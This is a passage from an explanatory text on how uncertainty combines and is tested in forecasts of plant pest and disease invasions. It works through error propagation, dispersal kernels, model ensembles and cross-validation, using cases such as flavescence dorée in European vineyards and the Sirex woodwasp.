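A model that includes government measures still captures only part of how people respond to an outbreak. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used phone records to track visits to American businesses and compared neighbouring areas with different rules. Visits fell by 60%, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of the fall. Most people had stayed away by choice, so a model that changed contact rates only on the date of an official order would have missed most of the change in behaviour.

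A good warning can look like a false alarm if the response to it prevents an outbreak. American agencies spent millions of dollars preparing for Zika and sprayed against mosquitoes, according to Carlson and colleagues. These measures may have prevented outbreaks in some of the counties mapped as suitable, though nobody has measured how many.

Behaviour can also change a quantity that the forecaster treated as fixed. Perkins and colleagues assumed constant birth rates when they projected 1.65 million infections among childbearing women. Six months before they published, El Salvador's government had advised women to put off pregnancy until 2018. To the extent that couples followed this advice, the projection was too high, even if the model correctly predicted how many people mosquitoes would infect.

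## How do the uncertainties combine, and do they always compound?

In the Danish cattle forecast, two errors that each doubled the estimated risk would together quadruple it. If half as many birds carried the virus as the forecast assumed, but cattle were twice as exposed to them, the errors would cancel. The accuracy of a forecast therefore depends on both the size of its errors and whether they tend to go in the same direction.

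### A chain of four factors

An assessor might estimate the damage from a pest by multiplying four numbers, one each for entry, establishment, spread and impact. For each number, the assessor might be 95% sure that the true value is between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate.

One might expect the product to be uncertain by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or a factor of 81. That is correct only if all four errors move together. Logarithms show why, because they turn the product into a sum:

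log(damage) = log(entry) + log(establishment) + log(spread) + log(impact)

If the error in each logarithm follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the 95% range extends 1.96*s* either way, and 1.96*s* equals log 3.

- *Independent errors*: the variances add up to 4*s*², so the standard deviation of the sum is 2*s*. The 95% range extends 2 log 3 = log 9 either way, and the damage is uncertain by a factor of 9.
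- *Fully correlated errors*: the standard deviations themselves add up to 4*s*. The range extends 4 log 3 = log 81, a factor of 81.

If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the factor is 3 to the power √(4 + 12ρ). A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 32.

Independent errors do less harm because four estimates are unlikely to all be far too low at once. In an invasion forecast, however, the errors often share a cause. An assessor who underestimates how much cold a pest can survive will probably also underestimate its establishment, spread and impact.

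The most uncertain input matters most, because variance grows with the square of the error. Suppose a model multiplies four independent inputs, one uncertain by a factor of 10 and the other three by a factor of 2. The product is uncertain by a factor of about 13. Knowing the three narrower inputs perfectly would reduce that only to 10, while narrowing the widest input to a factor of 2 would reduce it to 4.

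Uncertainty also raises the average outcome. If the original chain gives a best estimate of 1,000 tonnes of lost crop, with an even chance that the true loss is higher or lower, the mean loss is about 1,900 tonnes when the errors are independent and 12,300 when they are fully correlated. The mean exceeds the best estimate because a loss far above the estimate adds many more tonnes than an equally likely loss below it removes. A government that budgeted for a loss of 1,000 tonnes from each of many such pests would run short.

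### The chain behind a grape-loss forecast

Flavescence dorée is a bacterial disease of grapevines that a leafhopper carries from vine to vine. In *Risk to plant health of Flavescence dorée for the EU territory*, an EFSA panel (Jeger, Bragard and colleagues, 2016) forecast how much of the European grape harvest the disease would destroy in 2025 if control measures stayed as they were. The panel multiplied five factors, each with a probability distribution based on farm statistics or expert judgement, and repeated the calculation with at least 20,000 random draws.

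| Factor | Middle half of its distribution | Upper end ÷ lower end | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infested regions | 33–48 | 1.5 | 2% |
| Vineyard area per region | 10,991–60,893 ha | 5.5 | 31% |
| Share of vines infected | 0.008%–0.183% | 23 | 62% |
| Grape yield | 5.0–8.4 tonnes per ha | 1.7 | 4% |
| Annual harvests lost per infected vine | 2.6–3.6 | 1.4 | 1% |
| Total loss | 1,001–41,625 tonnes | 42 | |

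If all five errors moved together, their ratios would multiply, and the range for the total loss would span a factor of about 430. The rule for independent errors gives a factor of about 38, close to the 42 in the simulations. The mean loss was 56,084 tonnes, nearly seven times the median of 8,131.

The shares in the last column are approximate because they come from a straight-line regression that accounted for only 45% of the variance, but they still show where better data would help. The main source of uncertainty is the share of infected vines, for which the panel had no Europe-wide data. Its experts were used to judging particular wine districts and found a continental average hard to imagine. A perfect forecast of how many regions the disease would reach would hardly have narrowed the estimate of the loss.

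### Errors in a growth rate

An error in the growth rate compounds because growth multiplies each year. An infestation that grows at a continuous rate *r* multiplies by e^(*rt*) in *t* years, so over ten years a rate of 0.4 a year gives 55-fold growth, 0.5 gives 148-fold and 0.6 gives 403-fold. If a forecaster uses 0.5 when the true rate is 0.6, the true rate is 20% higher than the estimate, but the forecast size is too low by a factor of 2.7 after ten years and 7.4 after twenty.

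The error grows this fast because the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, as in the fully correlated chain. If the forecaster has the right average rate and the true rate varies around it independently each year, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical error after ten years is only a factor of about 1.4.

The same error in the growth rate affects a forecast of when an infestation will reach a given size less than a forecast of how large it will be by a given date. The infestation reaches 148 times its starting size after 12.5 years at a rate of 0.4, 10 years at 0.5 and 8.3 years at 0.6. An official planning when to have clean cuttings ready therefore faces an error of about two years, while the forecast number of infected fields in year ten varies sevenfold across the same rates.

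### Errors in the shape of a kernel

So far the form of the model has been correct and only its numbers uncertain. Structural uncertainty can be far larger. Compare two dispersal kernels, with the distance *r* in kilometres:

| Distance | exp(−*r*/2) | (1 + *r*/2)^−3 | Which is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.61 | 0.30 | Exponential, 2.0-fold |
| 5 km | 0.082 | 0.023 | Exponential, 3.5-fold |
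| 10 km | 0.0067 | 0.0046 | Exponential, 1.5-fold |
| 20 km | 0.000045 | 0.00075 | Power law, 17-fold |
| 50 km | 0.000000000014 | 0.000057 | Power law, 4 million-fold |

If the power law produced one 50 km jump every ten years, the exponential would produce one every 40 million years.

The 3.5-fold difference between the models at 5 km can be hard to detect because the fitting procedure can also adjust a spread model's transmission rate. Raising that rate 2.5-fold in the power-law model brings the two models within a factor of 1.5 of each other everywhere from 1 to 8 km. Surveys at those distances would need to be very good to tell the models apart, yet the same adjustment widens the gap at 50 km to 10 million-fold.

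Large data sets can sometimes rule out a *thin-tailed* kernel, one that falls at least as fast as an exponential at long range. For flavescence dorée, *Bayesian inference for spatio-temporal stochastic transmission of plant disease* clearly rejected thin-tailed kernels in favour of a power law with an exponent of 6. *Modeling stratified dispersal in forest pests* found the same for the mountain pine beetle in Alberta. A thin-tailed kernel could fit the occasional distant infestation only by making medium-length jumps too common, so the wrong shape also distorted the estimates of ordinary dispersal.

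Rejecting thin-tailed dispersal kernels still leaves many fat-tailed ones to choose from. In the Alberta study, fat-tailed kernels and kernels that mix short and long dispersal differed only slightly in fit. But small changes in a fat tail matter at long range. If the exponent in the table were 4 instead of 3, with the rest unchanged, 50 km jumps would be 26 times rarer.

The tail can also determine whether an invasion speeds up. Ecologists once modelled plant spread with bell-shaped kernels. According to *Consequences of intraspecific variation in seed dispersal*, they had to assume an unrealistic average seed travel distance of about 1,000 m to match historical spread. For the same average distance, kernels with more very short and very long jumps give faster spread, and some make it accelerate without limit. Two forecasts that agree on the speed of the front this year can therefore diverge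 more each year.

### When several models fit

The number of regions that flavescence dorée would infest depends on a choice of this kind. Jeger and colleagues counted 27 infested regions in 2015 and extended several curves that fitted the historical counts well:

| Curve | Infested regions in 2025 | Increase from 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the later years | 34 | 7 |
| Polynomial | 40 | 13 |
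| Logistic (S-shaped) | 52 | 25 |

The polynomial fitted best and the logistic curve fitted closely too, but the logistic curve added almost twice as many regions. The panel saw no clear reason to prefer one model. Its experts set the lower and upper quartiles of their distribution at 34 and 52. For the median, they subtracted three regions from the polynomial's 40 to get 37, because two had declared the disease eradicated and a third probably soon would.

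The *law of total variance* shows what an assessor leaves out by using only one curve. Let *Y* be the number of infested regions and *M* the model:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y*|*M*)] + Var(E[*Y*|*M*])

E[Var(*Y*|*M*)] is the *within-model variance*, the average uncertainty in each model's own forecast. Var(E[*Y*|*M*]) is the *between-model variance*, which measures how far apart the models' mean forecasts are.

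Suppose the three curves are equally credible and each has a standard deviation of 4 regions (an invented figure). The within-model variance is 4² = 16. The central forecasts of 34, 40 and 52 average 42, and their variance around that average is 56. The two variances add up to 72, which gives a standard deviation of about 8.5 regions.

An assessor who used only the straight-line model would have no between-model variance to report. An interval of two standard deviations either way would run from 26 to 42 regions, well short of the logistic forecast of 52. More data of the same sort would narrow that interval even if a straight line were the wrong model.

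### What averaging models leaves out

Whether an ensemble includes the between-model variance depends on how the forecaster combines its models. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* compares two methods. A *linear pool* averages the probabilities that the models give to each outcome, and its variance is the full sum above. A *quantile average* averages the models' values at each quantile, such as the median or the 90th percentile. It has the same mean as the linear pool, but its variance is never larger.

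If the three grapevine forecasts are bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 4, their quantile average is also a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. Two standard deviations either side of its mean is a range of 34 to 50 regions. The logistic model's central forecast falls outside that range, even though the model has a third of the weight. The linear pool still has a standard deviation of 8.5.

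*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* argues that forecasters should choose between quantile averaging and the linear pool according to why they think the models disagree. Quantile averaging suits disagreement that is like sampling error, as when several teams fit the same model to different small surveys, while the linear pool suits disagreement about how the world works. The grapevine curves differ in whether they show spread speeding up, so the linear pool seems the better choice.

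Neither method can include an error that all the models share. Suppose the errors of *n* models have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The error of their average has the variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

Adding models shrinks only the (1 − ρ)/*n* part. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models reduces the standard deviation of the error by 21%, and averaging an unlimited number reduces it by 29%.

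An error shared by all the models in an ensemble also doesn't make them disagree, so a narrow spread may mean that the models are right or that they are wrong in the same way. Several cassava models using the same faulty whitefly map could agree closely on a wrong arrival date. The grapevine curves all assume that past trends continue, and Jeger and colleagues warned that something new, such as insecticide-resistant leafhoppers, could lead to a result quite different from any of them.

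### How much noise a risk map withstands

A forecaster can deliberately add errors to a model and see how much the map it produces changes. Koch, Yemshanov and colleagues (2009) did this in *Evaluating Critical Uncertainty Thresholds in a Spatial Model of Forest Pest Invasion* for *Sirex noctilio*, a woodwasp that kills pines. The wasp is native to Europe, western Asia and northern Africa, and was found in New York State in 2004 and in Ontario in 2005.

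Their model simulates 30 years of entry through seaports, establishment, and spread across eastern North America, which it divides into about 156,000 cells of 5 by 5 km. The team called a cell's risk of invasion low if it was below 25%, high if above 75%, and medium in between.

They chose six parameters, including the chance of entry at each port, the growth rate of the trees and the maximum distance the wasp can spread in a year. They varied each one separately, first by up to 5% either way, then by up to 10%, and so on up to 50%, with 3,000 runs at each level.

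The maximum distance, which they had set at 50 km, mattered most by a wide margin:

| Noise in the maximum yearly distance | High-risk area that dropped to medium |
|---|---|
| ±5% | 3.4% |
| ±10% | 4.9% |
| ±15% | 9.8% |
| ±25% | 17.4% |
| ±40% | 27.7% |
| ±50% | 34.9% |

Koch and colleagues judged that the map began to lose stability when the maximum distance varied by between 10% and 15%. Varying any one of the other five parameters moved less than 9.8% of any risk class at any level of noise. Varying all five together by up to 40% made the results only slightly or moderately more uncertain in nearly all areas. The maximum distance accounted for most of the uncertainty, as a single factor did in the grape-loss chain.

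Almost no medium-risk area moved up to high. If the wasp reaches a cell in nearly every run, that cell's risk can rise only a little, but some runs with a shorter maximum distance will miss it. Noise in a parameter can therefore lower the risk shown on a map, even if the parameter's average stays the same.

Large areas kept their risk class even at ±50%. Places near the existing infestations stayed at high risk, and much of the inland south-east stayed at low risk. An official could act on the high-risk ratings near the infestations with some confidence, because the wasp has 30 years to cover a short distance.

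The low-risk areas are less certain, because they depend on the model's structure as well as its parameter values. No wasp in the model can jump farther than a set maximum, which is 75 km even when increased by 50%. The model also leaves out people who carry infested wood inland. Koch and colleagues did not test other structures, and they noted that even a set of several models might omit some plausible ones and include bad ones.

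The most important parameter also differed between regions. In the south-east, far from the known infestations, the growth rate of the trees mattered nearly as much as the maximum distance when the noise was large. The wasp would probably arrive there through a port, so the supply of suitable pines limits it more. A forecaster who used results from the north to decide which parameter to measure most carefully could therefore choose the wrong one for the south.

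### When errors shrink, cancel or stop growing

Forecast errors can also shrink, and the most reliable way to reduce them is to observe something partway along the chain. In the four-factor example, if inspectors count the established founding populations to within a factor of 1.5, the count removes most of the uncertainty in entry and establishment. The uncertainty in the damage then falls from a factor of 9 to about 5. The reports that ruled out slow cassava simulations reduced uncertainty in a similar way.

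A count also resets the error in a growth forecast. If surveyors measure the infestation accurately in year five, the forecast for year ten covers only five more years. Rates of 0.4 and 0.6 then give sizes that differ 2.7-fold instead of 7.4-fold. The count would also show which rate was more accurate, provided the rate stays the same.

Errors in the growth rate stop compounding once the pest has few places left to spread. Suppose one field out of 100 is infected at first and the infection follows a logistic curve, slowing as healthy fields become scarce. At yearly growth rates of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the number of infected fields after ten years is 36, 60 and 80. After twenty years it is 97, 100 and 100, so the rate hardly matters. In the cassava simulations by Godding and colleagues, the infected area three years after an introduction depended on whether the disease started near Lagos, Abidjan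 or Douala, but the maps after ten years were almost indistinguishable. The remaining error comes mostly from the estimate of how many fields can be infected. If 30 of the 100 fields hold a resistant variety that nobody has mapped, all three twenty-year forecasts will be too high by about 30 fields.

Errors can also cancel when the fitting procedure links them. In the four-factor chain, if the error in spread were always the exact opposite of the error in impact, only entry and establishment would add uncertainty, and the product would be uncertain by a factor of 4.7 instead of 9. The jump length and the transmission rate in the cassava model are linked in this way.

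Such a link holds only under the conditions that produced it, which for cassava are those of the Ugandan surveys. In the kernel example, the 2.5-fold adjustment improved the match at short range but worsened it at 50 km. Errors that cancelled in the source region, making a model look accurate there, can therefore stop cancelling when the model is applied to a new region.

### When the decision needs only a ranking

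An official may not need to know how large the damage will be, only which measure would reduce it most. Jeger and colleagues compared the existing controls on flavescence dorée with two stricter plans:

| Plan | Median loss in 2025, tonnes | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controls | 8,131 | 1,001–41,625 |
| Existing controls plus hot-water treatment of all planting material from infested regions | 4,904 | 546–26,431 |
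| Existing controls plus more inspection and removal of infected, abandoned and wild vines | 2,234 | 196–13,936 |

The ranges overlap heavily. Independent draws from the top and bottom rows would give the stricter plan the lower loss only about 62% of the time. Yet the panel thought it highly probable that both stricter plans would reduce the damage.

That confidence is reasonable because the errors in the rows are not independent. All three forecasts use the same distributions for vineyard area and grape yield. If the true area is twice the estimate, all three losses double and their order stays the same. Shared errors cancel when options are compared, but they remain when an ensemble combines its members' forecasts.

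The ranking is still as much an assumption as a result. The experts assumed that extra controls would mean fewer infected vines, which is hard to dispute. The order of the two stricter plans is less certain, because it depends on the experts' judgement that more inspection and removal would reduce infection further than hot water would. They also thought inspection and removal would be harder to carry out. If the official must decide whether hot-water treatment is worth its cost, the estimated number of tonnes and its wide range matter again.

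### Near a threshold

Small errors matter most when the basic reproduction number *R* is close to 1, because outbreaks die out below that value. In the simplest epidemic model, the share *z* of a large population that eventually catches the disease satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*). Raising *R* from 0.9 to 1.1 increases that share from practically zero to 18%, while raising *R* from 2.8 to 3.0 increases it only from 93% to 94%.

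In *Prediction of invasion from the early stage of an epidemic*, Pérez-Reche, Neri and colleagues (2012) studied a similar threshold with a soil fungus that spreads between dots of nutrient jelly. They varied the gap between dots from 8 to 18 mm and recorded the fungus daily for 21 days. Their measure of transmission, *T*, is the chance that an infected dot ever infects its neighbour. In their model, the probability of a large invasion is low at first as *T* rises, then climbs steeply and levels off near 1.

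To forecast an invasion, they average that curve over all plausible values of *T*:

P(invasion) = ∫ P(invasion|*T*) ρ(*T*) d*T*

Here ρ(*T*) describes how likely each value of *T* is, given the early observations. If all the plausible values are on the flat upper part of the curve, one can be confident of an invasion without knowing *T* precisely or predicting which dots the fungus will reach. If they span the steep part, a slightly different estimate of *T* can greatly change the forecast.

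Using only the best estimate can mislead near a threshold. In the simplest epidemic model, one imported case starts a large epidemic with probability 1 − 1/*R* if *R* is above 1, and never otherwise. Suppose *R* could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 with equal probability. The best estimate of 1 gives a probability of zero, but the average probability over the range is 4.4%.

Now suppose 50 infected people arrive separately. If each had an independent 4.4% chance of starting an epidemic, the chance of at least one epidemic would be 90%. The correct figure is about 45%, because all 50 arrivals share the same unknown *R*. If *R* is below 1, which is as likely as not, none of them can start a large epidemic. The shared error makes the total risk lower here than it would be if the arrivals were independent.

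## How can a model be tested before the outbreak arrives?

A forecast for Nigeria can't be tested directly until the disease arrives, because there are no Nigerian disease records to compare it with. Until then, forecasters can measure how much conditions in Nigeria differ from those in the data used to fit the model, which requires only maps of climate, crops and similar factors. They can also withhold some of their existing disease records, fit the model to the rest, and check how well it predicts the withheld ones.

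### Values outside the source range

Elith, Kearney and Phillips (2010), in *The Art of Modelling Range-Shifting Species*, introduced a measure of unfamiliar conditions called the *multivariate environmental similarity surface* (MESS). It scores a target site on each variable separately:

- A value outside the source range gets a negative score. The score is the distance beyond the nearest end of the range, as a percentage of the range's width.
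- A value inside the range gets a positive score. The forecaster takes the percentage of source sites with a lower value and the percentage with an equal or higher one, and doubles the smaller of the two. A value in the exact middle of the source sites scores 100.

The site's overall score is its lowest score on any variable.

Suppose temperatures in the source region run from 5 to 20 °C and the target site is at 23 °C. The site's temperature score is (20 − 23)/15 × 100 = −20. If its rainfall is typical of the source region and scores 90, its overall score is still −20, because the overall score is the lowest of the individual scores.

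A negative MESS score means the model must extrapolate, but it does not measure the size of the error. The three response curves that agreed from 5 to 20 °C gave chances of 0.68, 0.50 and 0.02 at 26 °C, and the MESS score for that site would be −40 whichever curve was right.

### New combinations and gaps

MESS looks at one variable at a time, so it misses new combinations of familiar values. Imagine a source region with eight survey sites in two groups:

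- *Cool and wet*: 5 °C with 1,250 mm of rain, 7 °C with 1,100 mm, 7 °C with 1,400 mm, and 9 °C with 1,250 mm.
- *Warm and dry*: 16 °C with 650 mm, 18 °C with 500 mm, 18 °C with 800 mm, and 20 °C with 650 mm.

The table shows scores for four target sites on MESS and two other measures, explained below. A high MESS score means that conditions are familiar, but a high score on either of the other two means that they are unfamiliar.

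| Target site | MESS | Mahalanobis distance ÷ largest at a source site | Dissimilarity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C, 650 mm (amid the warm, dry group) | 25 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 23 °C, 650 mm (hotter than any source site) | −20 | 1.6 | 0.29 |
| 18 °C, 1,250 mm (warm and wet) | 75 | 2.8 | 0.76 |
| 12.5 °C, 950 mm (between the groups) | 100 | 0.0 | 0.58 |

No source site is both warm and wet, yet MESS rates the warm, wet site as familiar.

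The *Mahalanobis distance* catches this problem because it takes into account how the variables move together. For two variables it is

*D*² = (*u*² − 2ρ*uv* + *v*²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here *u* and *v* are the site's distances from the source averages, measured in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the variables. In the example ρ is −0.91, because warm source sites are dry. At 18 °C and 650 mm, *u* is 0.97 and *v* is −0.94, which gives a distance of about 1.0. At 18 °C and 1,250 mm, only the sign of *v* changes, but the distance rises to 4.6.

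Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014) introduced the ExDet tool in *Here be dragons*. It separately reports values outside the range of the fitting data and new combinations of variables. To detect new combinations, it divides a site's Mahalanobis distance by the largest distance among the sites in the fitting data, so a result above 1 marks a combination more unusual than any in those data.

The Mahalanobis distance can also miss unfamiliar conditions. *Mahalanobis distances for ecological niche modelling and outlier detection* (Etherington, 2021) explains that it measures how far a point lies from the centre of a single bell-shaped cloud. If the source sites form two clouds, that centre can fall in the empty space between them. The site at 12.5 °C and 950 mm is at least 3.5 °C from every source site, but its Mahalanobis distance is zero and its MESS is the maximum of 100.

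A *dissimilarity index* deals with such gaps by looking for the nearest source site instead of the centre:

dissimilarity = (distance to the nearest source site) / (mean distance between source sites)

Both distances measure differences in conditions, not kilometres. The forecaster first puts the variables on a common scale and usually gives more weight to those that matter most in the model, though the example weights both variables equally. The site between the groups scores 0.58, three times the score of the site within the warm, dry group.

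### The area of applicability

In 2021, Meyer and Pebesma used this index to map a model's *area of applicability*, the places that differ from the fitting data no more than the records hidden during testing did. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* recommends reporting a model's accuracy only for that area.

The boundary's position therefore depends on the test. If the forecaster hides one of the eight source sites at a time, each hidden site has a dissimilarity of 0.32 from its nearest remaining neighbour. With 0.32 as the threshold, the area of applicability includes the site at 18 °C and 650 mm and excludes the warm, wet site and the site between the groups. It also includes the site at 23 °C, which is hotter than any source site but fairly close to one of them.

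If the forecaster hides a whole group at a time, the hidden sites have dissimilarities of up to 1.46, and all four target sites fall inside the area. The accuracy score will probably be much lower, because it now measures how well a model fitted only to cool, wet places predicts warm, dry ones. A forecaster should not combine the high accuracy from the first test with the large area from the second.

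### What these measures cannot detect

All three measures compare conditions without using any information about how the pest or disease responds in the target region, so they cannot detect a relationship shift. A Nigerian district with the same temperature, rainfall and whitefly numbers as an infected Ugandan district would pass every check, even if its farmers grew a resistant variety. Yates and colleagues likewise note that tools that map unfamiliar conditions cannot predict how a species will respond to them.

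The results also depend on which variables the forecaster includes. Leaving out an important variable can make a very different region look familiar. Irrelevant variables can make a suitable region look unfamiliar, because adding a variable can only lower a site's MESS score or leave it unchanged.

### What each way of hiding data imitates

In *cross-validation*, the forecaster divides the records into groups called folds, then hides one fold at a time, fits the model to the others, and scores its predictions for the hidden fold. The choice of folds determines which real task the test resembles.

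| What the forecaster hides | Real prediction task it imitates |
|---|---|
| Random records | Filling gaps between survey sites |
| Spatial blocks, such as every record in a 200 km square | Predicting an unsurveyed district in the same region |
| Environmental blocks, such as the hottest fifth of the sites | Predicting for conditions the data do not cover |
| Whole regions | Predicting a country or continent the pest has not reached |
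| Later years | Predicting the next stage of an outbreak already under way |
| Records of a simulated species | Any of these tasks, with a known right answer |

The cassava suitability map scored an AUC of 0.995 on randomly withheld records, but a Nigerian official needs a test that withholds whole regions.

Spatial blocks are meant to separate the hidden records from the records used to fit the model. Nearby places tend to be alike (*spatial autocorrelation*), so a model can score well by matching each hidden record to its neighbours. Forecasters often make the blocks about as wide as the distance over which this similarity fades. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling* (2025) used blocks 422 km wide for that reason and also tried 200 and 600 km.

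Withholding environmental blocks deliberately makes the model extrapolate. If the forecaster leaves the hottest sites out of the fitting, they can check whether the fitted curve keeps rising where the real one levels off. But the test covers only temperatures that occur in the data. A model that predicts well at 18 to 20 °C after being fitted to cooler sites may not predict well at 26 °C.

Leaving out whole regions to test a model works only if the species already lives in more than one region. *Climatic niche and potential distribution of Tithonia diversifolia*, a study of an invasive shrub, fitted one model to the native range and another to the African range, used each to predict the other range, and compared the results with the maps from local models.

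Tests on later years can be too easy, because a species usually stays in most of the places it already occupies. Suppose a pest occupies 300 of 1,000 districts and spreads to 30 more in five years. A forecast of no change would be correct for 970 districts, or 97%, but would miss all 30 new invasions. The study of Asian hornets in France avoided this problem by scoring only new records far from the first sighting.

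Forecasters should not use the same hidden records both to choose a model and to report its accuracy, whichever records they hide. If they try 50 versions and report the best score, part of that score is luck. They can get a fairer estimate of accuracy by testing the chosen version once on a separate set of records hidden in the same way.

### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Testing a map on random records rather than spatial blocks can greatly change how accurate it appears. In 2020 Ploton and colleagues tested a model of forest biomass in central Africa in several ways, and the share of variation it explained ranged from 53% down to 14%. For a global map of soil nematodes, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) got 46% with random hold-out and 19% with a spatial method. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* reports both results in its review of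 the dispute over testing methods.

Ploton and colleagues, like Roberts and colleagues in 2017, concluded that testing a model on randomly withheld records makes it look better than it is, because those records are too close to the ones used to fit it. They wanted the two sets to be independent, with enough distance between them that spatial autocorrelation no longer matters.

In a 2021 reply, *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux and colleagues argued that separating the records forces the model to extrapolate during the test even when the real task requires little extrapolation. If survey sites are spread evenly over a country, most places on the map have a site nearby, so a test that always predicts from 200 km away will exaggerate the map's errors. Their simulations showed this for two kinds of spatial cross-validation.

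Despite their paper's title, Wadoux and colleagues also found that random hold-out greatly overstated accuracy when the survey sites were clustered, as pest records usually are. Some researchers have still cited the paper to justify random hold-out, as recently as 2025.

Newer methods start from the places that need a prediction. One of them, *k-nearest neighbour distance matching*, works roughly as follows:

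1. Measure the distance from each place on the map to its nearest survey site.
2. Divide the survey sites into folds in many possible ways, and for each division measure how far the hidden sites are from the nearest remaining ones.
3. Choose the division whose distances are most like those in step 1.

Suppose half the places on a map are within 10 km of a survey site and the other half are about 100 km away. Random hold-out might test the model only at sites 5 km from those used to fit it, and large blocks only at sites 150 km away. With distance matching, the modeller would look for folds in which about half the hidden sites are close to a fitting site and half are about 100 km away.

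The 2026 preprint tested this by repeating and extending the simulation that Wadoux and colleagues had used. The team predicted forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin from 28 variables, with the simulated true values known everywhere. The fitting points were spread at random, missing from some areas, clustered, or confined to a separate region, and the team ran each layout 100 times. Distance matching estimated the error reliably for the first three layouts. Random hold-out was reliable only when the points were spread at random, and spatial blocks greatly overestimated the error for that layout.

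When all the points used to fit the model came from a separate region, every form of cross-validation, including distance matching, overestimated the model's accuracy. Counting only predictions inside the area of applicability brought the estimates closer to the true accuracy.

People who devised both distance matching and the area of applicability helped write the preprint, and its simulation covers one variable in one landscape, so independent tests on pests would be useful. But the failure in a separate region is easy to understand. Uganda is roughly 600 km across and Nigeria is nearly 2,000 km away, so no split of the Ugandan records can test a model at that distance. Conformal prediction, a method that turns errors on held-back data into prediction intervals, has a similar weakness.

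Wadoux and colleagues recommended taking a random sample of the mapped area and checking the predictions there. All sides agree that this is the best method where it is possible. A team can measure trees in an unsurveyed forest, but if it randomly sampled Nigerian cassava fields today, it would find no brown streak disease and learn nothing about where the disease would do well after it arrived.

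### Simulated species with a known answer

Real invasions seldom show why a transferred model failed, because new conditions, changed responses and poor records occur together. Qiao, Feng and colleagues (2019) separated these causes in *An evaluation of transferability of ecological niche models* by testing models on 16 invented species.

They condensed 19 climate variables for Eurasia into three and gave each species a spherical niche in the resulting three-dimensional space. Half the niches were narrow and half were wide. They then divided Eurasia into six regions, each with a sixth of the area where the species could live, fitted 11 algorithms to one region at a time, and tested them in the other five. They sorted the test sites into three kinds:

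- *Overlapping*: conditions like those in the fitting region.
- *New combinations*: each variable within its familiar range, but in a combination absent from the fitting region.
- *New values*: at least one variable outside its familiar range.

Their score adds the share of suitable sites that the model gets right (sensitivity) to the share of unsuitable sites it gets right (specificity), and subtracts 1. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.

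All 11 algorithms did well at overlapping sites and worse as conditions became less familiar. At sites with new values, six scored almost 0, while the other five still did better than guessing.

The algorithms failed in different ways. BIOCLIM treats any conditions outside the range at the recorded sites as unsuitable. At sites with new values, it and similar methods identified most of the unsuitable places but missed most of the suitable ones. MaxEnt generally found more of the suitable places there than the other algorithms did, but it also marked more unsuitable places as suitable. An official in a pest-free country could underestimate the risk by relying on a map from BIOCLIM or a similar method, or send inspectors to many places that need no inspection by relying on one from MaxEnt.

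The invented species respond to climate the same way everywhere, so climate differences between the regions must explain most of the fall in scores. Unfamiliar conditions can therefore make predictions worse, although Nguyen and Leung found no such effect in real invasions, where these conditions were rare.

The size of the fall is less informative because the invented niches have sharp edges and depend only on climate, and the records contain no errors. With real species, shifting relationships and uneven recording would add to the losses. Qiao and colleagues also left the algorithms on default or common settings, so careful tuning might change how the algorithms rank.

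The study treats any prediction beyond the data as extrapolation, however far beyond it is. The 2026 preprint instead describes a continuum from interpolation to extrapolation. Which approach is more useful depends on the pest. If its response changes gradually with temperature, predictions for a site 1 °C beyond the data should be much more reliable than for one 10 °C beyond. But even a prediction 1 °C beyond the data could be unreliable if a slightly colder winter would kill the pest.

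### A test across continents

Matsui (2026), in *Assessing the Transferability of Species Distribution Models*, tested whether forecasters could have predicted which models of three real plants would transfer well. *Oxalis latifolia* comes from the Americas, *Digitaria sanguinalis* from Europe and *Amaranthus retroflexus* from North America. By 1970, all three had spread over most of their present range in the invaded regions, so a plant's absence from an area there is less likely to mean that it has yet to arrive.

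Matsui fitted MaxEnt models to eight climate variables, using records from the native range alone or together with records from some invaded regions. Each model then predicted an invaded region whose records it had not used. There were 56 such predictions, for ten pairings of a plant with a target region. Matsui also tested every model by random hold-out on its own fitting data:

| Measure | Score in random hold-out | Score in the target region | Correlation between the two |
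|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.53 to 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Boyce index | 0.94 to 1.00 | −0.43 to 1.00 | −0.07 |

Every model scored well under random hold-out, including those that did barely better than guessing in the target region. For nine of the ten pairings, at least one candidate model reached an AUC of 0.8 or more there, but random hold-out did not help identify it.

The 56 predictions amount to far fewer than 56 independent tests, because they cover only three plants and many of the fitting data sets overlap. However, Matsui cites a larger 2017 study by Petitpierre and colleagues that found a similar result. They modelled each of 50 plants in ten ways. The Boyce index never fell below 0.75 when the models were tested on randomly held-out data, but it fell as low as −0.96 in the invaded regions.

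Matsui then examined the alternative of testing a model in a different region from the target, for example whether a model fitted to American records that does well in Africa also does well in Oceania. Matsui scored 36 such pairs using AUC, the Boyce index and RWIP, which is the cell-by-cell correlation between the transferred map and a map from a model fitted to local records.

The two scores in each pair correlated at 0.63 for AUC, 0.43 for the Boyce index and 0.83 for RWIP. Matsui concludes that testing in a separate region with RWIP is more reliable.

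The correlations are inflated because Matsui compared the higher score in each pair with the lower one, and sorting scores this way creates a correlation by itself. The higher and lower numbers from repeated throws of two dice have a correlation of about 0.48, although the dice are unrelated. The Boyce index's correlation of 0.43 is therefore no evidence that a model's score in one region predicts its score in another. The correlation for AUC is weak evidence, and the one for RWIP probably reflects a real link.

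Matsui's counts give a clearer idea of how much a separate region helps. Both maps in a pair reached an RWIP of 0.7 in 15 of the 36 pairs, only one did in 9, and neither did in 12. If either region can serve as the test and the other as the target, there are 72 cases:

| Result in the test region | Cases | Fell below 0.7 in the target region |
|---|---|---|
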